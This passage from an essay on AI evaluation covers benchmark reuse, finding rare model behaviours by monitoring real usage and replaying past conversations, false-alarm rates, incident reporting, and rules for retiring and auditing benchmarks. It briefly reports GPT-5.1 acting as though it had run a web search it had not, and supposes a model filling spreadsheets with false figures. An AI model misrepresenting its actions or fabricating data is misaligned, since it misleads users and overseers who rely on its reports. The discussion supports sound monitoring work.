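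Test builders can also save time by sharing software. Ghosh, ariG23498 and colleagues (2026) argue in *How to build and maintain an agentic evaluation* that reusing existing tasks and tools leaves builders more time for specialist knowledge and for checking results. According to the change log from Android Developers (2026), Google moved its programming test, Android Bench, to Harbor, a framework from the makers of Terminal-Bench, four months after the test's first release. Sharing software saves less time than having AI write the test, but builders can spend the saved hours on the checking that AI-written tests tend to lack.

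### Looking for behaviours that have no test

Building tests faster helps only once someone knows that a behaviour exists, and testing before release is a poor way to discover rare behaviours. If a model does something harmful in one conversation in 10,000, a thousand test conversations have less than a 10% chance of showing it even once. Ten million real conversations would contain about a thousand cases, though someone would have to look for them.

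Companies have tools for monitoring how their models are used, such as Clio, which Anthropic described in December 2024. In Clio, a model summarises conversations with Claude, leaves out private details and groups similar conversations, so that staff can see what people use Claude for without reading their messages. Tools like this are better at revealing unexpected uses than unexpected model behaviour. One might have shown OpenAI that people were increasingly asking ChatGPT for personal advice, but it would probably miss a model that fills spreadsheets with plausible false figures, because those conversations look ordinary.

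OpenAI researchers came closer to finding unknown behaviours in 2025. They took past ChatGPT conversations, removed the last reply and had a newer model write a new one. This showed that GPT-5.1 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search. Because the prompts come from real users, the model is also less likely to recognise a test. Researchers can use the method before a model's release, so it could in principle cut the time between a behaviour's appearance and the first report of it to almost nothing.

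The main drawback is false alarms. Suppose 1,000 of ten million conversations are harmful, and a detector catches 90% of them but also flags one in a thousand harmless ones. It would find 900 harmful conversations and wrongly flag about 10,000 harmless ones, so only about one flag in 12 would be correct. AI could do much of the sorting, but a person still has to recognise that a few of the cases have something new in common.

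Outsiders can't search this data and have to rely on incident reports. The AI Incident Database, which opened in 2020, draws largely on news stories, so it mostly contains harms that journalists have already noticed. A California law passed in 2025 requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, but it covers only the most serious events and wouldn't apply to an update that makes a model flatter people.

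Reports also have to reach people who understand them. OpenAI staff had seen the agents' message board before the Hugging Face break-in, so a better detector would not have helped. But the leaders who dealt with the July outage had not heard about the board. The company needed someone whose job was to collect odd observations from different teams and decide which ones were worth testing.

### Deciding in advance when to stop

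Developers could also save time at the end of a test's use by agreeing when to drop it. In September 2024, the top ten agents on SWE-bench Verified spanned 19.2 percentage points, and Dong and colleagues could separate them into three groups. Since March 2025, the top ten have formed only one or two groups. OpenAI kept reporting Verified results for another 11 months, and the last document for a leading model to include them appeared in April 2026. If developers had agreed to leave the test out of announcements once its top ten formed fewer than three groups, they would have dropped it about a year earlier.

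Few benchmark makers have written such a rule, and none of the best-known benchmarks seems to have been retired at a score fixed in advance. LiveBench came closest with its plan to change every question within six months, but its makers soon fell behind the monthly schedule. As with the universities' 5% Manifesto, there is no penalty for missing a voluntary target. Android Bench retires models instead of tasks, which keeps the list of results short but leaves the test unchanged. In June 2026 it archived seven models, including GPT-5.3 Codex, which it had added only two months before.

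A rule based only on close scores would also lead to mistakes. Scores on some benchmarks stay flat for a long time before jumping, so evaluators following the rule might retire those tests just before they become informative. A safer rule would require the leading models both to be statistically tied and to have solved nearly every solvable task. Verified would have met the first condition long before the second, since its current top ten models together solve 91% of the tasks but each solves only 76–80%. A sensible compromise is to stop ranking models by such a test but keep running it, which costs little.

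Setting a date to start building the successor may matter more than setting a date to retire the old test. METR's new tasks took nine months to build, and its old suite became unreliable once the best model's horizon reached 16 hours. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, METR would have had to start building when the horizon was still below three hours to have the new tasks ready in time. Nobody looking at the scores then would have thought the suite was unreliable, so the decision to start building has to come from a rule or a forecast.

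Replacing tests sooner gives evaluators less time to find their faults. Engineers had checked the tasks in Verified before its release, yet a stricter set of tests used by Dong and colleagues rejected 17.7% of the median agent's accepted solutions. The stricter tests also cut the leading group among the top 30 agents from 23 to five. This recovered a useful distinction from a benchmark that many people had given up on, without adding tasks, though it did not help to order neighbouring agents.

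Auditing an old test before replacing it is therefore often worthwhile, and auditing the replacement always is. If OpenAI had audited SWE-bench Pro's tasks before recommending the benchmark, developers would have waited longer for a recommendation but would not have spent months comparing models on a test with so many broken tasks.
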